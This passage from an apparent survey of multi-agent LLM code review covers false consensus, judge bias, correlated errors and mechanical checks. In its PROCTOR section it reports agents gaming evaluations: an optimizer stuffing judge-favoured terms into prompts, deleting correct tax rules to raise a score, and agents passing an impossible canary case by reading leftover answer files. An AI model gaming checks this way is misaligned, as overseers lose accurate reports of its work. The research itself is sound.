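The new rules address the second case fairly directly. The prompt requires the reviewer to include the critic's bug, so the reviewer can no longer dismiss it with a general remark. The first case could still happen, because the prompts make it easier to agree than to disagree, even though they are meant to remedy false consensus. A critic that agrees with everything does not have to cite anything, and the reviewer then has to keep every finding, however speculative. If the critic adds a speculative bug, the reviewer has to include that too.

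*Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) requires agents that answer questions about images to give the same answer and point to matching evidence in the image before they can end their discussion early. In a code review, the equivalent would be two agents citing the same faulty line and the same failing input.

### How much the repair proves

Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompts in response to the two cases they found in the benchmark, then scored the prompts on the same benchmark. They stopped after one revision, which limits the risk of fitting the prompts to the test, but some of the gain may still not carry over to other code. Kumar's full collection has 350 pull requests, so at least 250 remain for a separate test.

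The paper reports only F1, so it is unclear whether the new prompts removed false alarms or kept more reports of real bugs. Recall may have risen more than precision, because the prompts have the reviewer keep its own findings and add the critic's.

The scoring is also uncertain. Kumar checked 30 of the scoring model's classifications, and 83% matched labels assigned independently under the same rules. When a second model reclassified 127 comments, the two models agreed on 79%. The human comments used as the answer key are incomplete too, because reviewers do not write down every flaw. Kumar uses a separate "plausible" label for correct observations that no human made, but Qiu and Gill do not explain how such comments affect F1.

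The two papers' results are also hard to reconcile. None of the eight models in Kumar's test found more than 31% of the issues humans had raised. Even with perfect precision, a recall of 31% gives an F1 of 0.47, yet Qiu and Gill's single reviewer, which used Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.495. Either Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the later Sonnet 4.6, which found 30% in Kumar's test, or the two papers calculated their scores differently. The ranking within Qiu and Gill's study is therefore more useful than its scores.

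### Results on real repositories

The third test used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, an agent has to find the cause and write a patch that passes hidden tests. The reviewer and critic procedure solved 75.2%, MARS 72.6% and a single agent 71.6%. The procedure solved 18 more tasks than the single agent but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Qiu and Gill did not test what one agent could do with the same number of tokens, for example by writing several patches and choosing between them.

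This experiment used the original prompts, so it is not evidence for the three-reply rule. The main agent also had to write a plan and put it through review before editing the code, which neither MARS nor the single agent had to do. The plan could account for some or all of the gain.

Changing the model makes a larger difference than changing the procedure. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) ran 18 recent models on the same benchmark through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and got results from 64.0% to 89.4%. It is not yet known whether a critic still adds 3.6 points to a model near the top of that range.

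One task shows how a dispute can help. In the plotting library matplotlib, clearing a chart also erased settings that hid some of its labels. The single agent and MARS both left the faulty reset in place and added code elsewhere to restore the settings. Their patches, of 45 and 50 lines, failed the hidden tests. In the new procedure, the reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic objected and the reviewer accepted the correction. The main agent then changed the reset code directly in about 20 lines, and the patch passed.

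### When a review widens the task

Another task, an issue in the astronomy library astropy, asked for a new option when writing tables in one text format. The single agent solved it in 24 lines, but the new procedure produced a 32-line patch that failed. During planning, the reviewer had asked what would happen if a user called the `read()` function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the request. The main agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting.

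Qiu and Gill blame the wider scope, but they do not show whether the extra work was wrong in principle or the agent did it badly. Comparing the agent's work with the developers' own fix would help settle that. Still, the reviewer's question was not a proper finding, since it named no fault or consequence. It also concerned a plan, so there was no new code to cite. The useful citation at that stage is the sentence in the request that makes the extra work necessary.

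Agents also widen tasks when there is no critic. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), two models examined successful patches that were longer than the human fix and flagged scope creep in 50% to 65% of them. Goel and colleagues used a more objective test, reverting each block of a successful patch and rerunning the task's tests. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch could be reverted without causing a test to fail, and 89% of the ones the researchers probed changed how the program behaved. Human developers did no better, with about 14% of their blocks unneeded.

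Across all the patches, blocks written during a revision were only slightly more likely to be unneeded than blocks from the first fix (29% compared with 25%). But Goel and colleagues studied only successful patches, and no critic was demanding changes, so their figures don't measure how often a reviewer's speculation makes a patch fail.

They also asked models to justify every change in their own patches and drop any they could not defend. This caught 35.5% of the unneeded code, but about a third of the dropped blocks were needed. Automatically removing every block that the available tests did not require caught 67.3% but broke 11% of the patches. Qiu and Gill suggest a critic that checks scope. On these figures, such a critic would be better at flagging doubtful changes for the judge than at deleting them.

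### What a defender should have to cite

Under most published instructions, the defender is supposed to give evidence when it refutes a finding. The repaired prompts, much like the first stage of Agarwal's method, also limit the effect of an objection made without a citation. Such an objection requires the other side to look for evidence but does not remove the finding.

The same duty should apply to concessions. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that was already correct, then falsely blamed it for a later problem. The agents could not access the facts that would disprove the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. Across 14 models, agents damaged the work in anywhere from 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7).

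The researchers then added a written rule that the agent must present new, checkable evidence before undoing any verified work. Across two models and four coding tools, the damage rate fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. Requiring a defender to cite the faulty line before conceding would be a similar rule. Such a rule might also stop agents from admitting real faults, but the experiment cannot show whether it does, because every accusation was false.

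An agent that finds the evidence may still not act on it. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had already cited the evidence in the work's favour. Instead of a written rule, a program can block the change until the agent supplies evidence. Mao and colleagues tried one that intervened when the conversation showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence, and it reduced the damage rate to 10.8%.

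Citations carry a risk because a detailed argument can persuade even when it is wrong. Hao and colleagues showed three models a wrong answer with either generic text or plausible reasoning about the question. The specific reasoning raised adoption of the wrong answer from 78% to 87% for GPT-4o, from 12% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 36% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. These are not typical rates, since the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and the specific arguments were also longer. Still, a defender that cites a real line and misreads it may be more convincing than one that cites nothing.

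Someone therefore has to check what the citation proves. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) describes a system in which a program records each agent's position and changes it only when a message contains validated evidence. This prevents social pressure alone from changing the recorded answer, but it does not ensure that the evidence supports the new answer, and a genuine document can still carry a wrong label. In a test on 200 scientific claims, the system got 53.0% right and the unmodified baseline 49.0%, a difference too small to be conclusive. The system got 20 claims right that the baseline got wrong, and 12 wrong that the baseline got right.

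In a code review, the orchestrator can mechanically confirm that the cited file and line exist in the frozen version and match the quotation. The judge then has to decide whether the line supports the claim, preferably by running a check. Neither step helps much if every agent misreads the code in the same way.

Some true claims cannot be supported by citing a single line of code. If a prosecutor alleges that nothing checks a user's permissions, the evidence is the whole path from the request to the protected data. In other cases, the decisive code is outside the material under review. Kumar classified about a third of the pull requests as raising issues that depend on code beyond the changed lines. Yet the repaired prompts require the reviewer to cite code from the proposed change to confirm or reject a concern. A reviewer that cannot find code to do either has to guess or break the rule,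 because the prompts do not allow it to leave the question open.

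## How far can the judge be trusted?

A judge with no stake in the work can still reach the wrong verdict. It may respond to how an argument sounds instead of what it proves, lack the evidence to settle the dispute, or not know the subject well enough to tell a good argument from a bad one. All three weaknesses can produce a confident verdict with plausible reasons, but they need different remedies.

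| Weakness | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric sways the judge | It dismisses a real flaw because the defender's reply is long and technical | Make the judge check the cited code and write its reasons before its verdict |
| Decisive evidence is missing | The answer depends on code that no agent can see | Return "unresolved" and name the missing evidence |
| The judge lacks the ability | It cannot tell which of two research plans is better | Run an experiment, or ask a human expert |

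### Rhetoric in detective-story debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates between language-model agents. Each debate was about a detective story with a known culprit. One agent accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They took turns describing the scene, making their cases and rebutting each other, and the rules forbade them to invent facts. Each participant read one debate, chose a suspect and earned a small bonus for choosing correctly.

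In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They used four interventions:

- Anchoring rearranged the argument to exploit people's tendency to stick with what they read first.
- Verbosity made the speeches longer and added a supporting reason.
- Fallacies introduced faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations.
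- Jargon used technical or legal language that added no substance.

The researchers applied each intervention sometimes to the culprit's accuser and sometimes to the other side. They could therefore measure how far it moved people toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. They defined the shift as:

Shift = ½ × (P₁ − P₂)

Participants sided with the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker's speeches were the rewritten ones, and 50% of the time when the second speaker's were. Half the difference gives a shift of about 8.5 percentage points. The statistical model's estimate was 8.6.

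| Intervention | Shift toward the rewritten side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined effect is statistically significant. The differences between the four are small compared with the uncertainty, so the study is not good evidence that verbosity, for example, works better than jargon.

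The study may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models toward the rewritten side and moved none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the rewritten argument. A defender in a real review could point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. The verbose speeches also contained an extra reason, so some participants may have responded to that reason rather than to the length.

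The participants were also unreliable judges. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average of about 52%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the rewritten side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. The researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Among participants who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only a correlation, but it fits the advice to make a judge work from the code instead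 of the speeches.

### Rhetoric and model judges

In the detective study, language models only helped to select the debates, so the 8.6-point shift is not an estimate for a model judge. The earlier experiment by Hao and colleagues is more direct evidence that models can be persuaded, because detailed but wrong reasoning led them to adopt wrong answers more often.

Wahi describes a similar problem in PROCTOR, where an optimizing agent rewrites a second agent's prompt to raise that agent's score. One judge compared the second agent's explanations with a reference explanation and gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with stock wording full of those terms. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, although the second agent had become no better at identifying problems.

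A tidy appearance can have the same effect even when no one argues for the work. Wahi had a model rate code from 1 to 5 and compared its ratings with reference scores. One service repeatedly reserved memory and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The model praised the code's conventional style and gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The model also noticed other code that silently discarded every error, and praised it as defensive. Telling the model to look more carefully would not have helped in that case, because it had already seen the problem and misjudged it.

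Wahi tried to correct this leniency by changing the instructions. Four rounds of tighter definitions, extra verification steps and limits on scores for known defects did not improve exact agreement with the reference scores. In the next round, Wahi kept the scoring rules the same but required the model to write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

Having the judge give its reasons before its verdict raised the number of exact matches from 23 to 28 out of 54 code directories, though this was only three more than the original instructions had produced. Human experts scored just 15 of the directories. The reference scores for the other 39 came from another model, which Wahi had adjusted to match the experts on those 15. The gain is modest, but the change takes almost no extra effort, and a judge that writes its verdict first may then invent reasons to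 support it.

### A judge without evidence

A judge can also give a confident answer when nothing it has examined could settle the question. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, studied this problem with MARCH, a published system for detecting false statements by language models. They gave it two solutions to the same programming problem, one correct and one with a subtle bug, and it had to pick the correct one. Three agents processed each solution:

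1. The solver read the problem and the solution, then formed an opinion on whether the solution was correct.
2. The proposer turned that opinion into a list of claims to check.
3. The checker read the problem and the solution, but not the solver's reasoning, and decided whether each claim was true.

The solution with more surviving claims won. MARCH has no prosecutor or defender, but its checker does part of a judge's work. Hiding the solver's reasoning from the checker is like giving a judge a fresh context, because it stops the checker from repeating an earlier opinion.

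Aly and colleagues ran the agents on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, across about 2,000 comparisons. They also asked the same models directly which solution was correct. On the main benchmark, the direct answer was right 73.4% of the time and MARCH was right 20.7% of the time. MARCH scored below the 50% expected from random guessing because it usually declared a tie.

In 76.6% of comparisons, the proposer asked identical questions about both solutions, so the answers could not distinguish between them. The checker also agreed with 80.7% of the claims it received. The agents still produced claims, checked them and returned a result without an error, so the system gave no sign that anything was wrong. The larger model did no better, and easier problems helped the system much less than they helped the direct judge.

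Aly and colleagues conclude that evidence must meet two conditions:

- It must be independent of the answer under review. Otherwise the checker rereads the answer and agrees with it.
- It must differ between the candidates. If the evidence is the same for both, it cannot favour either, however reliable it is.

When a system checks two conflicting answers against retrieved documents, the documents usually support one better than the other. In code, a claim such as "the function returns a list" may be true of both a correct and a faulty solution, so the judge can't use it to tell them apart.

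### What counts as evidence in a review

A code review usually concerns one piece of work, so the judge decides whether each reported flaw is real instead of choosing between two rival solutions. Useful evidence is more likely under one answer than the other, so the judge needs tests that would fail if the flaw were real. If no test of the pagination function counts the items on a page, a defender's report that all the tests pass doesn't show whether the function returns the right number of items.

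Comments and tests written by the code's author are not independent evidence that the code is correct. A comment saying that callers have already checked the page number is only the author's claim. If the author misunderstood the slice, the tests may expect four items on a page of three. Running those tests is an executed check, but it repeats the misunderstanding. The specification that the orchestrator recorded before the review is a better source for the expected result.

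### When the judge should abstain

Aly and colleagues turned the repeated questions into a simple test for when to abstain. If the proposer asks the same questions about both solutions, the system withholds its answer. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers or making extra model calls, and it can run before the checker starts. The table shows its effect on the main benchmark.

| Difficulty | Direct answer, accuracy | MARCH, accuracy on all comparisons | Comparisons answered after the test | MARCH, accuracy on those answered |
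|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.3% | 28.7% | 62.5% | 43.5% |
| Medium | 75.0% | 21.2% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Hard | 45.1% | 13.5% | 37.9% | 28.9% |
| All | 73.4% | 20.7% | 50.6% | 36.9% |

The test filtered out mostly wrong answers. Before the test, MARCH was right on 20.7% of all comparisons. After it, MARCH answered 50.6% of them and was right on 36.9% of those, or 18.7% of all comparisons. The withheld half therefore included correct answers to only 2% of all comparisons, so MARCH had been right on about 4% of that half.

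Even with abstention, MARCH did much worse on the half it answered than the direct judge did on everything. A team with these results should use the single model and treat the repeated questions as a warning that the three-agent procedure is unsuitable.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. If the proposer repeated its questions in 76.6% of comparisons and the system withheld answers in exactly those, the system should have answered in 23.4%, not 50.6%. The paper also gives a second pair of accuracy figures, 4.4% for MARCH and 43.7% for the direct answer, without saying which comparisons they cover. The figures may come from different subsets, since the experiment used two benchmarks and two models. The exact share of repeated questions is therefore uncertain, but the direction of the result is clear.

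A review could require the judge to name, for each verdict, one piece of evidence that would have been different if the verdict were wrong. If the judge could not, the orchestrator would record "unresolved". The main advantage of this rule is that it does not depend on the judge's sense of certainty. In the experiments on announced penalties, models often answered when they should have abstained. The judge could still name irrelevant evidence, so the rule would work best when the evidence is a test result or a line of code that the orchestrator can look up.

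A person or another check must deal with every finding the judge leaves unresolved. A judge that abstains on everything makes no errors but is useless, so teams should report accuracy together with the share of findings the judge decided. If the judge left two-thirds of the findings unresolved, for example, an accuracy of 95% applies only to the remaining third.

### Judging research proposals

Some questions have no quick test, so the judge has to rely on expertise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Given two proposals, the model had to predict which one an experienced researcher preferred.

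Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. They also limited how often one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

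The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Most models scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tasks.

Even the best result is uncertain. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score from guessing is about five percentage points. If 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would average around 60%. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time.

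The human estimate is also approximate. Different researchers had often scored the two proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues sampled a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original judge, then checked which score was higher. A more usual comparison gave 83% agreement, but it covered only the 50 of 92 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

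These figures come from pairs selected because the preference was strong. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with held-out colleagues on only 53% of comparisons. Agreement across the whole set was no higher after discussion, at 49%, and rose only among judgments made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. When experts disagree this much, a judge's accuracy is hard to define, and a low score may partly reflect the lack of an agreed answer.

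Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had been prompted by the same question.

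A review judge might favour whichever side it reads first, or reject a valid finding because the request did not mention that problem. The orchestrator can check for an order effect by asking for a second verdict with the two sides reversed. If the verdict changes, the orchestrator should leave the finding unresolved. This check won't catch a judge that gives the same wrong verdict in both orders.

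### More time and better feedback

The researchers may have had too little time, and the models too few resources. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that each researcher spent about ten minutes on a proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The researchers had 150 minutes for 15 proposals, which is consistent with the estimate. Another commenter raised the possibility of more debate between agents. Debate might expose a mistaken assumption in a proposal, but it would not show whether the proposed experiment succeeds.

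Models can do much better when they receive experimental results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models research problems from AI development and had them design a series of experiments. A separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported the result. Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The human baseline came from 24 experts, with at least two on each of the eight tasks.

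TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills and mostly cover different models, so comparing them does not prove that feedback explains the gap. In TasteVal, a model can see a poor first idea fail and then correct it. A judge of research proposals has only the text, as does a review judge that cannot run the code. When an experiment is feasible, asking for one is likely to be more useful than asking for another opinion.

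### Mechanical checks before model approval

Wahi's remedy for an unreliable judge is to limit its authority. In PROCTOR, a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, and a model's approval never overrides a mechanical rejection. The system applies this rule to proposed changes to a prompt:

- Apply the change only if M = 1 and T = 1.
- Keep the change only if R after the change ≥ R before it.

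M is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check. These checks limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works. T is 1 if a model grader, which Wahi calls the Teacher, approves the change. The grader assesses what the mechanical checks cannot, such as whether a new instruction will apply beyond the cases that prompted it. R is the share of evaluation cases that the system passes.

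The grader reads only the text of a change, so it cannot know what the change will do. After an approved change, the orchestrator reruns the evaluation and restores the old prompt if the result falls. Over about 50 rounds of optimization, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The evaluation result fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
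| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the scoring rules with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a case that should have been impossible | 1 |

The six reversals are the best evidence for the rule, because the grader had approved all six changes. One of them cut the pass rate on a set of cases from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi does not report how many changes the grader approved in total, so its error rate cannot be calculated. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since most sets had fewer than 20 cases and a repeated run could change the result by one case.

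The other seven are less consistent evidence. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the mechanical check allowed only one, so the optimizer may have followed its instructions. The placeholder incident appears in the list of mechanical rejections, but Wahi says elsewhere that the early prototype accepted the change and a person caught it later.

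Wahi calls the impossible case a canary, a test that no agent can pass without cheating. The first one arose by accident, when a set of 47 contract cases required the agent to report a harmless full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed all 47 because they had found the answers in files left from earlier runs. When Wahi removed their tools and the old files, the pass rate was 68.1%. Wahi now adds such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

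### Applying the rule to findings

In a code review, the same precedence rule would limit the judge's verdicts. If a test reproduces the failure the prosecutor described, the judge could not dismiss the finding just because the defender argued well. But a passing test would not require the judge to dismiss a finding, because the test might not exercise the alleged flaw. The judge would still decide whether the test is relevant and how serious the consequence is.

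The expected answer used to produce a mechanical result must also be correct. In one of Wahi's cases, a program that imported human reviews labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. An agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the evaluation counted its answer as wrong. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to improve the score.

The judge should therefore be able to report that a check looks faulty, even though it cannot overrule the result. A person can then correct the check and rerun it. If the judge could overrule the result, a defender could get past a failed check by persuading the judge that the check was wrong.

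Checks that examine text also miss anything their author did not anticipate. Wahi's search for instructions to run commands matches known phrases, so a differently worded instruction could pass. Wahi found no mechanical remedy for some errors. In one contract review, for example, the judge marked an agent's answer as a failure because it reported an illegal three-year term but not a stray semicolon, and no simple check can establish that the three-year term is more serious.

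Letting an agent retry after a rejection creates a further risk. PROCTOR lets the optimizer revise a rejected change up to three times, with the grader's earlier objections in its context. A change that passes on the third attempt may be better or only better suited to that grader. A defender that rewrites its reply after each adverse verdict would have the same chance to tailor it to the judge, which is another reason to have the judge rule on a single exchange.

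In Wahi's largest recorded run, the agents used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose a problem, draft a change and grade it, while rerunning the evaluation took about 45 million. The mechanical checks use no tokens, so it made sense to run them first and the full evaluation last. In code review, a short test may take less compute than another round of argument, in which case the orchestrator can run the test before asking the judge to rule.

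### A proposed judge with four roles

Wahi also proposes splitting the judge's work among four agents. The design rates code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness and maintainability, instead of ruling on a list of findings.

| Role | Task | Nearest role in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Records facts about the code, such as which errors it handles and what the tests cover, without giving a score | None |
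| Advocate | Argues for the highest score that the record supports | Defender |
| Challenger | Argues for a lower score and names serious defects | Prosecutor |
| Adjudicator | Checks the arguments against the record, explains its reasoning and then gives the scores | Judge |

The examiner collects facts before any agent argues, because a model that has already reached a conclusion may collect only the facts that support it. The other three agents must argue from the examiner's record.

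Fixed caps then limit the scores. A confirmed critical memory leak or unhandled failure limits robustness to 2. Unprotected data shared across the program, or a program written as one large file, limits maintainability to 2. The overall score also cannot exceed any individual score of 3 or less. For example, if the adjudicator would give a program 4 for robustness but confirms a critical memory leak, the robustness score drops to 2 and the overall score can be no higher. The caps prevent the adjudicator from acknowledging the leak but excusing it because the code is tidy.

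Wahi published the design without testing it and does not claim it works. Earlier attempts to improve a single judge are a reason for caution, because two of the rounds that brought no gain had added score caps for particular memory leaks as instructions that the model could ignore. A program that lowers the score automatically would enforce the caps more reliably, but a model would still decide whether a critical leak exists.

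The examiner's record has a similar limit. It is independent of the advocate's and challenger's arguments, but it is still a model's reading of the code. If the examiner misses the place where the program releases memory, the challenger can cite the incorrect record and the adjudicator may confirm a leak that does not exist. Running the program under load and measuring its memory use would provide evidence independent of that reading.

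The design also needs four model calls instead of one. Wahi warns that debate can make a judge more confident without making it more accurate. A fair test would compare the four agents with a single judge that writes its reasons first and works under the same program-enforced caps. If the single judge did equally well, the design could keep the caps and drop the extra roles.

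## What if all the agents make the same mistake?

Agents have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 20% of findings. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of findings. If they always make the same errors, all three are wrong on 20%, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. A prosecutor, defender and judge that share one model fall between these extremes.

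Unlike false consensus, correlated error does not require communication. Keeping two agents apart stops one from persuading the other, but both may still misread the same line of code because they learned the same thing in training.

### How much errors overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two reviewers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each reviewer accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

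Joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 4% + 16% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This share rises from 4% when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) to 20% when they are identical (ρ = 1).

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models. In one version, a simple classifier used each model's internal activity to infer whether the model treated a statement as true. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. For two reviewers with 20% error rates, that difference would lower the joint error, the rate at which both are wrong, only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured joint error was lower for different-family pairs than for same-family pairs with one type of classifier (8.9% versus 9.8%),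 but higher with another (8.9% versus 8.4%). Joint error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so model family was a poor guide to choosing a pair.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33%. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

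The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often two models are wrong together. It also transfers poorly to verdicts, because two judges who must either uphold or dismiss a finding always agree when both are wrong. For a review, it is more useful to measure how often the judges are wrong about the same findings.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes for k judges:

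Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never be unanimously wrong. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous items, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed and took the majority of 100 human answers as correct.

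Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often a large group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 of 330, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. On programming tasks, the rate of joint failure was 7.9%. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers can get these problems right.

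A majority vote may discard the right answer even when one model has it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

An orchestrator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues present each claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share an error. In a review, the claims could be "this function can return more than `size` items" and "this function never returns more than `size` items". The check misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.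 After the models' tendency to answer "yes" was removed, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset.

### How Refute-or-Promote works

Agarwal designed Refute-or-Promote to filter out false reports of security defects, including those that several agents agree on. The method varies the reviewers' instructions, context and model, and requires that a check be executed. Some agents argue, like prosecutors, that a candidate defect is real, and others argue, like defenders, that it is not. The orchestrator, rather than a separate judge agent, applies the rules for passing each stage, and a person reviews the final findings.

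1. Preparation: The orchestrator selects the latest stable release. Research agents collect past vulnerabilities in the same software and in similar projects, while another search identifies the most frequently edited parts of the code.
2. Search: At least three agents examine different parts of the code, each with different background material. Later searches receive the reasons why earlier candidates passed or failed.
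3. Stage A: One agent argues for the candidate flaw and two argue against it. The two opponents see only the bare claim.
4. Stage B: Two agents argue for the flaw and three against it. Some receive the full record so far, some receive a selective summary, and others see only the claim. One opponent uses a stronger model.
5. Stage C: An agent tests the claim by running the software. Others argue over its severity, and they lowered the rating in eight of nine measured cases.
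6. Stage D: An agent from a different model family receives a short summary and the relevant places in the code, then makes its own critique.

An opponent that sees only the claim has to trace the code itself. If it reaches a different conclusion, that is more informative than another endorsement from an agent that has read the whole argument.

The review rejected about 79% of 171 candidates overall and 83% under the settled protocol, but these rates do not show how many rejections were correct. Outcomes outside the project are better evidence about the candidates that survived. They include four entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, one of them still confidential, and eight security fixes that maintainers accepted without a register entry.

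Each stage's contribution is unclear. Agarwal says that Stage A rejected about 63% of candidates and Stage B about 42% of the rest. Applied to 171 candidates, those rates account for all of the roughly 135 rejections, yet Agarwal also attributes about five rejections to the model from another family. The totals merge several rounds of searching, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Ten reviewers and one test

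The executed check became mandatory after reviewers made a mistake about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten dedicated reviewers, including one on a stronger model, wrongly agreed that the library responded differently to two kinds of invalid message, a flaw that could reveal information about encrypted data.

An agent with a fresh context then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The two cases that were supposed to differ returned identical values. The reviewers had all assumed that one kind of message would get through and overlooked a later check that also rejected it.

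If ten reviewers each had an independent 20% chance of endorsing a false finding, all ten would do so about once in ten million cases. A shared assumption is a far more likely explanation for their agreement. Agarwal sometimes says that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw, but that seems to be the number of agents in the whole campaign.

### When agents reject a real flaw

The agents also made the opposite mistake with the flaw in lcms2, the colour-management library. They unanimously recommended against reporting it because they thought triggering it required an implausibly large file. A person overrode the decision, and another agent, whose task was to search the range of possible inputs, found that a much smaller file was enough. Asking the reviewers to cite the faulty line would not have corrected their mistake, which was about how easily the flaw could be triggered.

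Nobody knows how many other real flaws the method rejected, because Agarwal did not measure recall. One suggested remedy, which Agarwal has not tested, is to start another agent with a fresh context after every unanimous rejection and instruct it to confirm the flaw. A team could also estimate how many real flaws the method rejects by executing checks on a random sample of rejected findings.

Making the reviewers more independent does not necessarily save real flaws. The effect depends on how the system combines their opinions. Suppose two defenders each wrongly refute 10% of real flaws:

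| Rule | Real flaws lost, independent errors | Real flaws lost, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| One refutation is enough to reject | 19% | 10% |
| Both defenders must refute | 1% | 10% |

Stage A uses the stricter rule, under which a more varied group of defenders is more likely to include one that is wrong. Sending each refutation to a judge keeps individual defenders from having a veto.

Agarwal ran all the campaigns alone, with expert knowledge of the field, and made several decisions that the agents could not make. Agarwal also assigned many of the earlier rejections to stages in retrospect. No experiment removed stages one at a time to measure their effects. The cases show that each kind of safeguard can catch an error, but not how often it does or whether the full sequence is worth the effort.

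### Different roles on one model

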